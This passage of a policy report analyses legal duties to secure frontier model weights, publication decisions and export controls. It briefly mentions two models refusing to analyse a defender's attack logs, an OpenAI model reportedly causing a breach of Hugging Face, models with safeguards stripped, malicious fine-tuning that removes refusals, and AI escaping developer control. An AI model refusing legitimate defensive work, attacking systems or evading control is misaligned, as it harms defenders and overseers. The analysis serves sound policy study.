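The Code probably leads to the same result, but its glossary complicates this. Zacherl reproduces a passage under which "model", in the context of assessing and reducing risk, generally means all the relevant versions together, including those with few or no safeguards. Since security measures are a way of reducing risk, the duty on that reading would last until all those versions are public, and the company would pointlessly have to keep guarding even the file it has published. It makes more sense to apply the duty to each version separately, as the glossary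 also allows.

How much the private version needs guarding depends partly on whether people can get an equally good one elsewhere. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed. Someone who wants a published model without refusals may therefore only have to wait for another user to make one. The company's private version may still work better, because removing refusals crudely can damage a model's other abilities. If the private version works no better, stealing it saves the thief only a little time.

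Legislators could draft the law so that publishing one set of weights ends the duty to secure that set alone. Developers would then have to list their files, which would burden open developers most, because they may keep dozens of checkpoints and test versions of a model that is already public. The law could reduce this burden by exempting any private file that gives no materially greater help with serious harm than the published version with its refusals removed. Developers would have to test for this, but they should be running such tests before publication anyway.

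### Publishing after a theft so that defenders have the model

After thieves copy its best model, a company might decide to publish the weights so that hospitals, banks and software maintainers can use the same tool as their attackers.

Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 gives this idea some support. After Hugging Face was hacked, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus refused to analyse the attack logs, so the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind the hack*). Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender" (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*). Willison thought the incident made the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was hurting software security (2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science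 fiction that happened*).

Both duties continue until the company publishes the weights. A thief who keeps the copy has not made it available to the public, and good security can still prevent a second theft. The position is less clear if the thief sells copies on a criminal market, where anyone with the money and the right contacts could download the weights. The Code does not specify whether that makes them "publicly available".

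Publication ends both duties for that file, but it does not excuse an earlier breach. If the company ignored its own security practices, California's Attorney General can still seek a penalty. The Code also allows signatories to put a model on the market only if they find the risks acceptable. The theft may affect that judgement, because some of the harm could now happen whether or not the company publishes.

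The effect of publishing the weights depends on who already has them. If dozens of criminal gangs do, publication mostly helps defenders, but if a single intelligence service has them and keeps them secret, publication gives the model to everyone else who might misuse it. A less drastic option is for the company to give trusted defenders online access to a version that will analyse attacks. That would have solved Hugging Face's immediate problem without anyone publishing a closed model, though defenders would depend on the company to choose them and to keep the service running.

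A drafting change could require a developer that wants to publish its weights in response to their theft to give the authorities perhaps two weeks' notice. The developer would also have to report the theft even if nobody had been hurt, as Arnold and Llerena recommend. Officials could use the time to warn likely targets and to say whether they know who has the weights. The burden on open developers would be light, since the rule would apply only after a theft. Two weeks is a long time during an attack, so the authorities should be able to shorten the period. The law should also say that silence from them does not block the release, or the notice could turn into a requirement for permission.

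### Publishing to end a costly duty

A company has stopped selling a two-year-old model but still pays to store it securely. It publishes the weights, mainly to save the money.

The company's motive makes no difference under either text. Both duties end because the weights are no longer unreleased and the public can download them. The company breaches neither duty if it protected the weights properly until then and followed its own rules for deciding on a release.

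Few companies should need to publish a model's weights just to end the duty to secure them. Deleting the weights securely costs very little, ends the duty under the Code, and leaves nothing to steal under SB 53. A company that wants to keep its old model can also revise its SB 53 framework to require less security for it, provided it publishes its reasons. In Europe, open models have been catching up so quickly that a better one will often have ended the duty already. A company that publishes anyway probably also wants goodwill, users or outside research.

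The more serious gap concerns the risk assessment. SB 53 requires a public report when a company deploys a "new frontier model" or a substantially modified one. A model that customers have used online for two years is neither, so the company could argue that it may publish the weights without a new report, even though the old report assumed that the company's filters would stay in place. The company's framework may still require a new review before any deployment, but the public would not necessarily see the results.

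The Code handles this better, because signatories must update their report to the AI Office when the model's "affordances", meaning what its circumstances allow it to do, change materially. The Code lists release and distribution strategies among the sources of risk, and publishing the weights is probably the biggest change in distribution a developer can make. It is less certain that the update must come before publication. The Code requires that order for "a deliberate change to a model", and a company could argue that it has changed only who can obtain the model.

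One drafting change would treat the first publication of weights as a new deployment. The company would have to reassess the model on the assumption that users will remove its safeguards, and publish a summary no later than the weights. A developer that publishes its models from the start would have almost no extra work, because it has to report at that point anyway. Most of the extra work would fall on companies that open their older models later. Some might delete those models instead, and researchers would lose access to them. Requiring only a short report for models clearly weaker than those already online would avoid most of that loss.

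## Do security duties push developers to keep weights closed?

Duties to secure weights probably have little effect on whether large developers publish them, though the evidence is too limited to rule out some effect. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon have all published weights since the EU's duty took effect in August 2025. Meta has also withheld several models since then, citing their risks, "security" and performance rather than the burden of a security law. The duties may even encourage publication, because a developer that publishes its weights usually no longer has to secure them.

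If security duties discouraged developers at all from publishing weights, that would matter to people who see open models as vital to the economy. Brookings, an American think tank, argues that policies impeding open-weight providers are the single greatest potential threat to US leadership in AI.

### Statements about theft

To justify strong security, a company has to explain what a thief could do with its model. Suppose it writes in its public framework that a stolen copy could help terrorists make a pathogen, and a year later it wants to publish the same model's weights. A regulator, a journalist or a victim's lawyer can quote the framework against it.

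METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template based on the EU Code and SB 53, shows how closely securing weights can be linked to withholding them. One of its risk tiers covers models that can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. The company must reach the third of RAND's five security levels before developing such a model, and before offering it to outsiders must verify the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. A company can't verify the identity of everyone who downloads published weights, so placing a model in this tier both triggers the security requirement and rules out publication. METR offers the tiers as illustrations, not recommendations.

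In this template, however, the identity check, not the security measures, prevents publication. If the company's statement about theft is true, the danger is a reason to withhold the model whether or not a law required the company to record it. If the statement is no longer true because other models have caught up, the company can revise it and explain why. Such statements therefore mostly discourage releases that should be reconsidered. They could do unjustified harm if security staff exaggerated a threat to get a bigger budget and the company later found the exaggeration awkward to withdraw.

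### Money already spent

Past spending on guarded servers, background checks and monitoring is a weak reason for a company to keep its weights closed. The company may feel that publishing them would waste the money, but the money has already been spent, and the same equipment will protect the next model.

The argument is stronger if we compare costs before training starts. Suppose, with invented figures, that security costs $20 million while a company trains a model and $10 million for each year it keeps the weights private afterwards. Without a duty, a company that plans to publish could skip both, saving $30 million compared with a closed rival by the end of the first year after training. With a duty, both companies pay the $20 million, so the open one saves only $10 million and loses two thirds of the financial advantage of being open.

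This assumes that an open developer would otherwise leave its weights unprotected, which is unlikely, since a leak during training would give rivals an early copy and spoil the launch. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that closed companies invest "vast resources" in preventing theft because developers cannot monitor dangerous uses of open models (CNAS, 2024). On this account, companies spend on security because they have decided to stay closed, so their strong security does not show that security made them closed.

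### Cautious lawyers

The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" security without defining the term, and SB 53 does not define "unreleased". In 2024, some people expected company lawyers to respond to SB 1047's vague rules by advising against publication, which was reasonable for a law that restricted releases.

A duty to secure weights gives a cautious lawyer less reason to advise against publishing them. If the lawyer doubts that the company's security is adequate, the company can remove the problem by publishing the weights or deleting them. The vague standard that could hold up a release in Europe is the Code's separate rule that signatories may release a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable.

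A vague security duty probably discourages partial releases more than full ones. A company that shares its weights only with selected researchers remains under the duty, so its lawyers may well recommend online access instead. The company would then lose a way to learn about a model before deciding whether to publish it.

### Habits of secrecy

Under strong security, few people can access the weights, several must approve each copy, and network limits slow large transfers. Publishing a model then requires approval from people whose job is to keep the weights inside the company. Researchers who prefer to share their work may go elsewhere, and those who stay may stop proposing publication.

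The technical obstacle is small, because a company that has decided to publish needs only one approved transfer. Companies can also plan for publication from the start. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff record which type of release they expect for each frontier model (internal, limited, controlled, closed or open) while they are still anticipating its capabilities. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, not the security team, makes the final decision.

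OpenAI and Amazon have both published the weights of some models and kept others private, so a developer that guards some weights can still publish others. Guarding weights could still make publication rarer, because employees might decide not to propose it, and outsiders would never hear about those decisions.

### How the duties can reward publication

Under SB 53 and the EU Code, a developer no longer has to secure weights it has published. The saving is probably small, because a company with newer models keeps most of its security staff and equipment anyway, and it can end the duty for an old model by deleting it instead. In Europe, publishing is less certain to end the duty for a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, because Article 55 of the Act does not state when the duty ends.

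The Code's exemption for models inferior to the best open one mostly saves money for signatories other than the publisher. The publisher gives up the chance to sell exclusive access to its model while its competitors' costs fall, so no company has much reason to publish for the exemption alone. A company with many older models would benefit a little, because its release could exempt them too.

The exemption can also make it cheaper to keep weights closed. Suppose a company is considering publishing an old model to save the cost of guarding it, but a rival publishes a better one first. The company's duty then ends, and it can keep its weights private without paying for legally required security. This partly offsets the incentive to publish.

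### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, three days after the EU duties took effect. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before releasing them, OpenAI retrained the larger one to remove its refusals and measured how dangerous it became, because it knew that users could do the same.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, researchers used a method they call malicious fine-tuning to try to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with web browsing. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the successful ones. For cybersecurity, they trained the model to write and run code in capture-the-flag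 challenges, exercises in which a hacker breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the retrained model with other open and closed models.

The retrained model still performed worse than o3, an older closed OpenAI model. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either field, even with OpenAI's own advanced training tools. High is the level at which the company's rules call for strong safeguards before deployment. OpenAI also found that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss without any retraining.

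METR (2025) reviewed the method, at first from an early draft of the paper. It did not try to assess the model's abilities overall or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. The tests also covered only two of the three kinds of risk that OpenAI tracks, leaving out AI self-improvement.

Malicious fine-tuning tests can inform both security and release decisions, because they measure what someone could do with the weights, however they got them. If the retrained model adds little danger, the company can publish the weights, and a theft would do little harm. If the retrained model is very dangerous, the company has reason to guard the weights and not to publish them. Strong security and closed weights could therefore occur together because of the test results, even if the security duty has no effect on publication.

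OpenAI had valuable secrets and had signed the EU Code when it published the weights of gpt-oss. Two days later, it launched GPT-5 and kept that model's weights private, so the gpt-oss release does not show that such a company would publish its best model.

### Meta's change of course

Meta had built much of its reputation in AI on open models, but its position shifted before SB 53 became law. Fortune (2025) reported on 31 July that Mark Zuckerberg expected superintelligence to raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". The company had already refused to sign the EU Code.

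In April 2026, Meta launched the first Muse Spark as a closed model, along with a new version of its safety framework, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents as a more rigorous update of the old one. A safety report on Muse Spark came out the same day. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay on countries that build their own models, quotes Meta's finding that Muse Spark reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards and "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". This is the clearest refusal to publish weights on grounds of risk that a large American developer has given since the duties began. Fortune noted at the time that Muse Spark was even less accessible than rivals' paid models, because Meta kept it mostly for its own products and offered selected partners a private preview.

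Four months later, in August 2026, Meta began publishing weights again. It released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model derived from Muse Spark, and promised to open version 1.2 of Muse Spark itself. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports on an accompanying essay in which Zuckerberg argued that advanced AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a few companies or governments. Meta kept its promise in October by releasing Muse Spark Open. Lambert had guessed that this was version 1.2, and PyTorch, whose tools Meta recommends for customising the model, confirms it in the headline *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

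Meta says that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds its framework requires for release. The difference from April is probably due partly to the extra safety training and partly to the progress of other open models. Lambert places Muse Spark Open above the Chinese GLM 5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, all four of which people could already download. Under Meta's framework, staff compare each new model with similar models from other developers, so a release that would have stood out in April might not have in October.

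Meta has not published the weights of all its models. It released Muse Spark 1.3 in September without deciding whether to publish the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In October it launched its strongest models, the Muse Wonder series, through a paid online service. On launch day, it had not said whether it would publish those weights (Constantin, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, 2026). Days later, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons.

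| Model | Date | Weights | What the developer said |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-oss | August 2025 | Published | Retrained for harm, it stayed below "High" capability and added little to existing open models |
| Muse Spark (first version) | April 2026 | Withheld | High risk before safeguards; unsuitable for open release in its current form |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Published | AI should be widely distributed |
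| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Withheld at launch | Undecided |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Withheld | Security and performance, as a general policy for its most advanced models |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Published | Everyone should have access to the best models; it met the framework's thresholds |

Wang's "security" could refer to misuse of the model, national security or protection of the company's technology. Even if he meant protection from theft, he did not say that a legal duty required it.

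The timing also makes the duties an unlikely explanation for Meta's decisions. SB 53 was in force throughout 2026, both when Meta closed Muse Spark and when it opened a later version. The main legal change between the two was that the European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, and Meta announced its return to open weights within about ten days. If the duties pushed developers strongly towards secrecy, this change should have made Meta less likely to publish. Stronger enforcement also gives developers more reason to escape the duty by publishing, so one could read the timing as evidence for that incentive, but Meta's competition with other developers is a more plausible explanation.

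Kitson links the release of Muse Spark Open to a different European rule, which exempts open-source models from documentation duties, though the model's licence is probably too restrictive for it to qualify. Muse Glimmer is more likely to qualify, because Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and it may be too small to count as a systemic risk.

SB 53 may let a company publish the weights of an existing online model without a new report. Meta's framework also addresses this gap: Meta promises to update its report on a model that moves from a closed deployment to an open release. The same reports must describe how the company protects its weights, so readers can use one document to compare its statements about theft with its reasons for publishing.

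### Which of these models did the duties cover?

Some of the models in the table may have been trained with too little computing to fall under the laws, even though their developers are large enough, and a duty cannot discourage the publication of a model it does not cover. Training takes roughly six computing operations per token of text for each active weight, meaning each weight the model uses for that token. Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its weights for any one token, so each training token takes about 250 billion operations. The model would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 40 trillion tokens and California's threshold of 10^26 after about 400 trillion.

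Meta may well have trained Muse Spark Open on more than the 40 trillion tokens needed to reach the EU threshold, but the 400 trillion needed to reach California's would be a great deal. This estimate ignores the operations added by later rounds of reinforcement learning, which have become a larger share of training. Still, it is quite possible that the EU's security duty covered the model before publication and California's did not. The larger gpt-oss model uses only about 5 billion weights at a time and would need more than 300 trillion tokens to reach even the EU threshold, so it was almost certainly outside both laws.

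These releases are therefore weaker evidence than they look. A company that readily publishes models below the thresholds may still hesitate to publish one above them because of the duties, the model's abilities or its commercial value.

### Companies that were already closed

Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. It made that choice years before any law required it to secure them, so the duties cannot have caused the choice. OpenAI went six years without releasing an open-weight language model, starting in 2019, and Google kept its Gemini models closed from the start, while publishing smaller ones under the name Gemma. The duties could have helped to keep these companies closed, but a simple count of closed developers would overstate the laws' effect, because it would include decisions made before them.

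Anthropic says its concern is dangerous capabilities. In *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive wrote that open models without such capabilities are a public good. In a September report, Anthropic called the open model GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it, according to a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article in *Media Monitor* (2026). A company that believes this about a rival's model has a reason to keep its own stronger models closed even if the law requires no security.

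### Money, rivals and governments

Revenue explains much of the pattern, even without legal duties. According to Fortune (2026), the Llama models gave Meta influence over other developers' work, while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. Meta now sells access to Muse Wonder and limits free commercial use of Muse Spark Open. Lambert reports that other prominent open-weight developers have similar terms, which let them claim a share of the income when another company runs their model for customers. Some companies, however, profit from openness. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more such models.

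Competition can push a company to open or close its weights, depending on its position. A developer that is behind loses little by giving its model away and may gain users and take business from the leaders, while one that has caught up has more to sell. Meta's choices in October fit this well, since it opened a model that already trailed several Chinese ones and kept closed the one it considered close to the best. Lambert also points out that two smaller Western developers, Reflection and Mistral, had announced scores for new models but not yet published the weights when Meta released a stronger model.

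Fear of copying is harder to assess. FDD (2026), a think tank in Washington, notes that American developers have accused Chinese companies of distillation, but distillation also works on closed models, so keeping weights closed protects only partially against it. Fear of copying does not seem to have been decisive for Meta. Wang expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and regarded foreign adoption of its core principles as a good result.

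Governments can also discourage publication without passing a law. After the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, Daniel Remler of CNAS said the whole industry was "kind of frozen in place" while it waited for a more coherent policy, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Those models were closed, but a developer planning an open release had even more reason to worry, because it could not have withdrawn the weights afterwards. That summer, American officials were also reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open models. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

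Private requests from officials leave little public evidence. If an official asks a company to delay a release, the company may say only that the model needs more testing. An outsider could then easily mistake the effect of the request for the effect of a security duty.

### Chinese developers

Chinese companies are a useful comparison because the American state laws have little practical effect on them and none of the major ones appeared on the first list of signatories to the EU Code. They have published far more model weights than their American rivals. A timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss as the key open-weight release of August 2025, and Z.ai's GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as those of the first eight months of 2026. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) also counts recent models from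 DeepSeek and Alibaba as part of the Chinese lead.

The security duties do not explain this difference. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, before SB 53 and the EU's duty took effect, and OpenAI and Anthropic already kept their models closed by then. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) starts its account with two shocks to Chinese developers in late 2022. The United States cut off exports of the most powerful AI chips in October, and OpenAI brought advanced language models to the public in November. Companies that were short of chips and behind in the market had good reason to share their models, regardless of any legal duty to prevent theft.

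The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes Beijing's support for open weights as part of a national strategy and a hedge against American limits on computing power. Moonshot uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, a day ahead of schedule. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, had said he was surprised that Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

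The Chinese government has not promised to allow open weights forever. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that when Xi Jinping called for openness in July, he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. That month, according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis company citing Reuters, officials were meeting Chinese AI companies to discuss restricting foreign access to advanced models, possibly including open ones. The officials also said they could make it an offence under China's National Security Law to steal or leak a company's proprietary model technology. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* stresses that nothing was decided at that stage and that the government had published no rule.

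If China did adopt a rule against leaks, its developers would no longer be a comparison group without security duties. Researchers could in principle check whether those developers then published less, but the rule would probably come with export restrictions, which would have a much larger and more direct effect on publication.

### The CNAS analysis of October 2026

Beijing announced draft export controls in October. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a sign that China may be shifting away from its long embrace of open models.

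Many countries rely on other people's open models for this. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national or regional projects, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral. It warned that if Meta kept its future frontier models closed, many such projects would have to find other models. Chinese models are the main alternative. Saif Khan, another participant in the June event where Remler spoke, expected much of the world to prefer them, at least on the margin, to American frontier models. A Chinese restriction would therefore affect people who had turned to those models to avoid depending on American companies.

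A government's plan to control exports of models prompted the CNAS analysis, though its title sometimes makes it relevant to the argument about security duties. A developer under an export restriction may be unable to publish, whereas one under a weight security duty can end the duty by publishing. If open releases from China become rarer after the draft controls, that will not be evidence that security duties discourage publication elsewhere.

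*No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, an opinion article in The Straits Times on 23 October 2026, argued that Beijing was not cutting off the supply of open models but was making clear that it could.

### What data could separate the effect

Researchers cannot isolate the effect of the duties using the public record, because the companies they cover are also the ones with the most capable models, the most revenue to protect and the closest contact with governments. There are also very few of these companies. If the duties cut the chance that a large developer publishes a given model from 30% to 20%, a researcher would need about 290 models subject to a duty and 290 comparable models not subject to one to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance. At the current rate, large developers would take many years to produce that many.

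Researchers could learn more by comparing models just above the legal thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations with models just below, if developers disclosed how much computing they used. A sudden drop in open releases at a threshold would suggest that the law matters, since a model's abilities and commercial value should not change abruptly there. However, the EU Act's 10^25 threshold also triggers duties to test models and reduce risks, which could explain a drop there. California's 10^26 threshold is better for this purpose because SB 53 imposes lighter duties, although they include publishing risk assessments as well as protecting weights.

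The exemption in the EU Code could provide another test. When a new open model overtakes several closed ones, the Code's security duty ends for those closed models on the same day. Their developers should then become more willing to publish them if the duty had been discouraging publication, or less willing if they had been tempted to publish to escape the duty. But an overtaken model is also worth less money and adds less risk, and both make publication more likely anyway. So researchers would have to compare signatories with developers that the Code does not bind, such as Meta, after the same event.

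Internal documents would probably be more informative than any of these comparisons. The most useful would be dated records of release decisions, including the proposals a company rejected, what its lawyers advised, and how much it would have spent on security without a legal duty. Companies may not want to publish such records, but the EU's AI Office already receives reports in which signatories explain why they considered a model's risks acceptable. It could ask companies whether the cost of securing weights, or the prospect of ending that cost by publishing them, affected a decision to publish. It could then release the answers in anonymized form.

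## What happens when the law restricts publication itself?

A law that makes developers guard their most dangerous models seems consistent if it also forbids them to publish those models, because both rules keep the same weights from the same people. But somebody then has to decide which models are too dangerous to publish. Mistakenly refusing permission deprives researchers and businesses of a useful model, and a government can enforce a refusal only against developers it has power over. No US statute requires permission to publish weights, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and three proposals in Congress would let the government block releases.

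Suppose, using the invented figures from earlier, that publishing a model would do 500 units of harm and bring 600 units of benefit. An official who counts only the harm will block publication. The law would then be consistent, but the public would be 100 units worse off. If the benefit were only 400 units, the same decision would leave the public 100 units better off.

### The 2025 export rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned exports of AI chips, but it also created the first US export control aimed at model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for some companies based in the United States and allied countries.

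The rule did not apply to published weights. US export regulations generally do not cover software and technical information that anyone can freely obtain and pass on, and the bureau judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. As a result, a company that could not get a licence to send its weights to one customer in Vietnam could lawfully have posted them publicly.

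The rule also would have let companies export the weights of closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their training had passed the threshold. A foreign buyer could download the better model anyway, so blocking the weaker one would have achieved little. Six months later, the EU's Code of Practice included a similar comparison, but used it to let a company stop guarding its weights.

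On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Officials argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries, and neither reason concerned open weights. Commerce kept its general power over exports, which includes telling a single company that it needs a licence to export a particular product.

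### The federal actions of June 2026

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers would share models with the government before public release so officials could assess them for national security and cybersecurity, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that the government could have access for up to 30 days and that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

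On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

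Because Anthropic's customers had never received the weights, Commerce had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. This goes further than the 2025 rule, which controlled the weights. It is unclear whether the export laws allow this.

Such a requirement would be even harder to meet for a developer that wanted to publish weights. Anthropic could in principle have built a system to check its users' nationality and reopened the service to Americans, but nobody can check the nationality of everyone who obtains a published file, since anyone who downloads it can copy it for others. A licence requirement covering all foreigners would therefore amount to a ban on publication unless Commerce granted the licence.

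The export regulations mostly stop applying to weights once they are published and freely available, so Commerce has to act before then. Suppose a company plans to publish on Tuesday and the letter arrives on Monday. The company could argue that publication will take the weights outside the rules. Commerce could answer that the weights are still controlled on Monday, and that offering them to every foreigner is the export it has forbidden. Few companies would test the point, since a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

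This gives developers a bad incentive, because officials have time to stop a company that announces its plans and volunteers for a federal review, but not one that posts only a download link, as Mistral did in 2023. A government that wants developers to cooperate before publication would do better to promise to use export controls only under stated conditions.

The exclusion may also be less secure than it looks. It requires that people be free to pass the material on, and Commerce could question whether weights under a licence as restrictive as Meta's qualify. The regulations also still control some material after it has gone online, including certain encryption software and computer files for making guns. Commerce could try to add a similar exception for model weights without waiting for Congress, though a court might then have to decide whether it violated the right to free speech.

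### What export controls can reach

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after publication, but only if they are applied in the right places. The most obvious time to apply controls is before publication, while the developer still has the only copies. After that, a government has to target what people need to run the model or the companies that help them get it.

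Chip controls limit an adversary's use of published weights at scale, because running thousands of copies takes a data centre. They do little to stop someone from running a single copy. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, fits on two desktop computers. The government could also try to make American websites remove a model, but people could keep sharing it by BitTorrent, as they did with LLaMA in 2023.

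US export controls have even less effect on models from abroad. A licence requirement for American companies does not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights or an American from downloading them. To prevent that, the US government would need to ban the use or import of the models. It debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

Blocking the release of Amazon's Ergo would have kept little from attackers, who could already download a stronger Chinese model. Based on the measurements cited earlier, blocking a model that beat every open one would have delayed attackers' access to similar capabilities by roughly three months, or longer for cyber capabilities. That delay could be valuable if software maintainers used it to fix flaws. China's draft export controls could lengthen it if Beijing applies them strictly.

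### The proposals before December

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It would have required large developers to describe their cybersecurity for model weights in a public framework, much as California does. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the draft also called for a study of weight security. Unlike the state laws, the draft would have made some incidents reportable even if they hurt nobody.

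The draft would have suspended some state AI laws for three years, and summaries differ on whether these included state limits on publication. The American Action Forum lists "release conditions" among the state rules the draft would have displaced. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the clause as covering only laws that specifically regulate model development, and says states could still have regulated distribution after deployment. On that reading, the draft could have suspended California's rule on securing weights but left states free to regulate how people share weights that are already public. A state rule that developers must meet before publishing would have been a borderline case.

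*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

Anthropic circulated its own draft in October. It would have let the government block a launch if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The risk would have had to come from the model developing a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. These conditions resemble the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, but SB 53 doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

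The draft drew strong criticism from people who favour regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than a House bill by Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that the draft might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. A new law with a high threshold could do this by restricting the existing powers that Commerce used in June to force two models offline within days. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

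### Weights in the FRONTIER Act

The 22 July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House bill Hashim preferred, deals with model weights in more detail than SB 53. Trahan has since revised the bill, so its wording may have changed, but the July version shows how a federal law could handle both theft and publication.

Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework that includes cybersecurity "to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". Whether weights are "nonpublic" depends on whether the public has them, whereas California's "unreleased" suggests that the duty lasts until the developer releases them. The federal duty would therefore probably end if someone leaked a model onto a public website, as the duty under the EU Code does.

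SB 53 lets companies choose their own level of security. Under the July text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks within 180 days, and an independent auditor would check every year whether each large developer had followed its own framework. The minimum requirements would rule out weak security plans if they set a real level of protection, rather than just listing topics for companies to write about.

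The bill would cover large frontier developers, defined as those that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. A start-up with modest sales and billions from investors would have to protect its weights, which SB 53 does not require. As in California, the bill would not cover most companies that only fine-tune a published model.

The developer would have to report a theft even if nobody was hurt. It would have 72 hours to do so after learning enough to reasonably believe that someone had gained unauthorised access to the weights, altered them or copied them out.

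The same clause creates a problem for open developers because it applies to the weights of any frontier model, including published ones. As in California, fine-tuning a downloaded copy in breach of its licence might count as an unauthorised modification. Because the clause lacks California's injury requirement, a developer with a strict licence might have to report every forbidden derivative it learned of. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) mentions only access and exfiltration in its summary of this clause, which suggests the sponsors were thinking of security breaches. Adding "nonpublic" to the clause would solve most of the problem, but it would also exclude tampering with the official copy of a published model.

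The July text also fills a gap in California's rules on publishing an older model. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new public report no later than the release. A company that had sold online access for two years could not rely on its original risk assessment when it published the weights. The definition covers only changes that call for a new assessment, so the company could still argue that none was necessary. The Under Secretary would write the criteria for deciding this.

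A provision on confidential deployment could help with staged releases, such as giving a model to software maintainers before releasing it to the public. It would let a developer postpone its public report while supplying a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, as long as the developer sent the report to the government.

### Benefits and risks in the July text

Licensed outside organisations would assess at least every six months whether the very largest developers' precautions were adequate. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is more favourable to open developers than SB 1047, whose list of relevant considerations did not mention benefits. A company could cite the benefits to hospitals, universities and small businesses that would use its weights.

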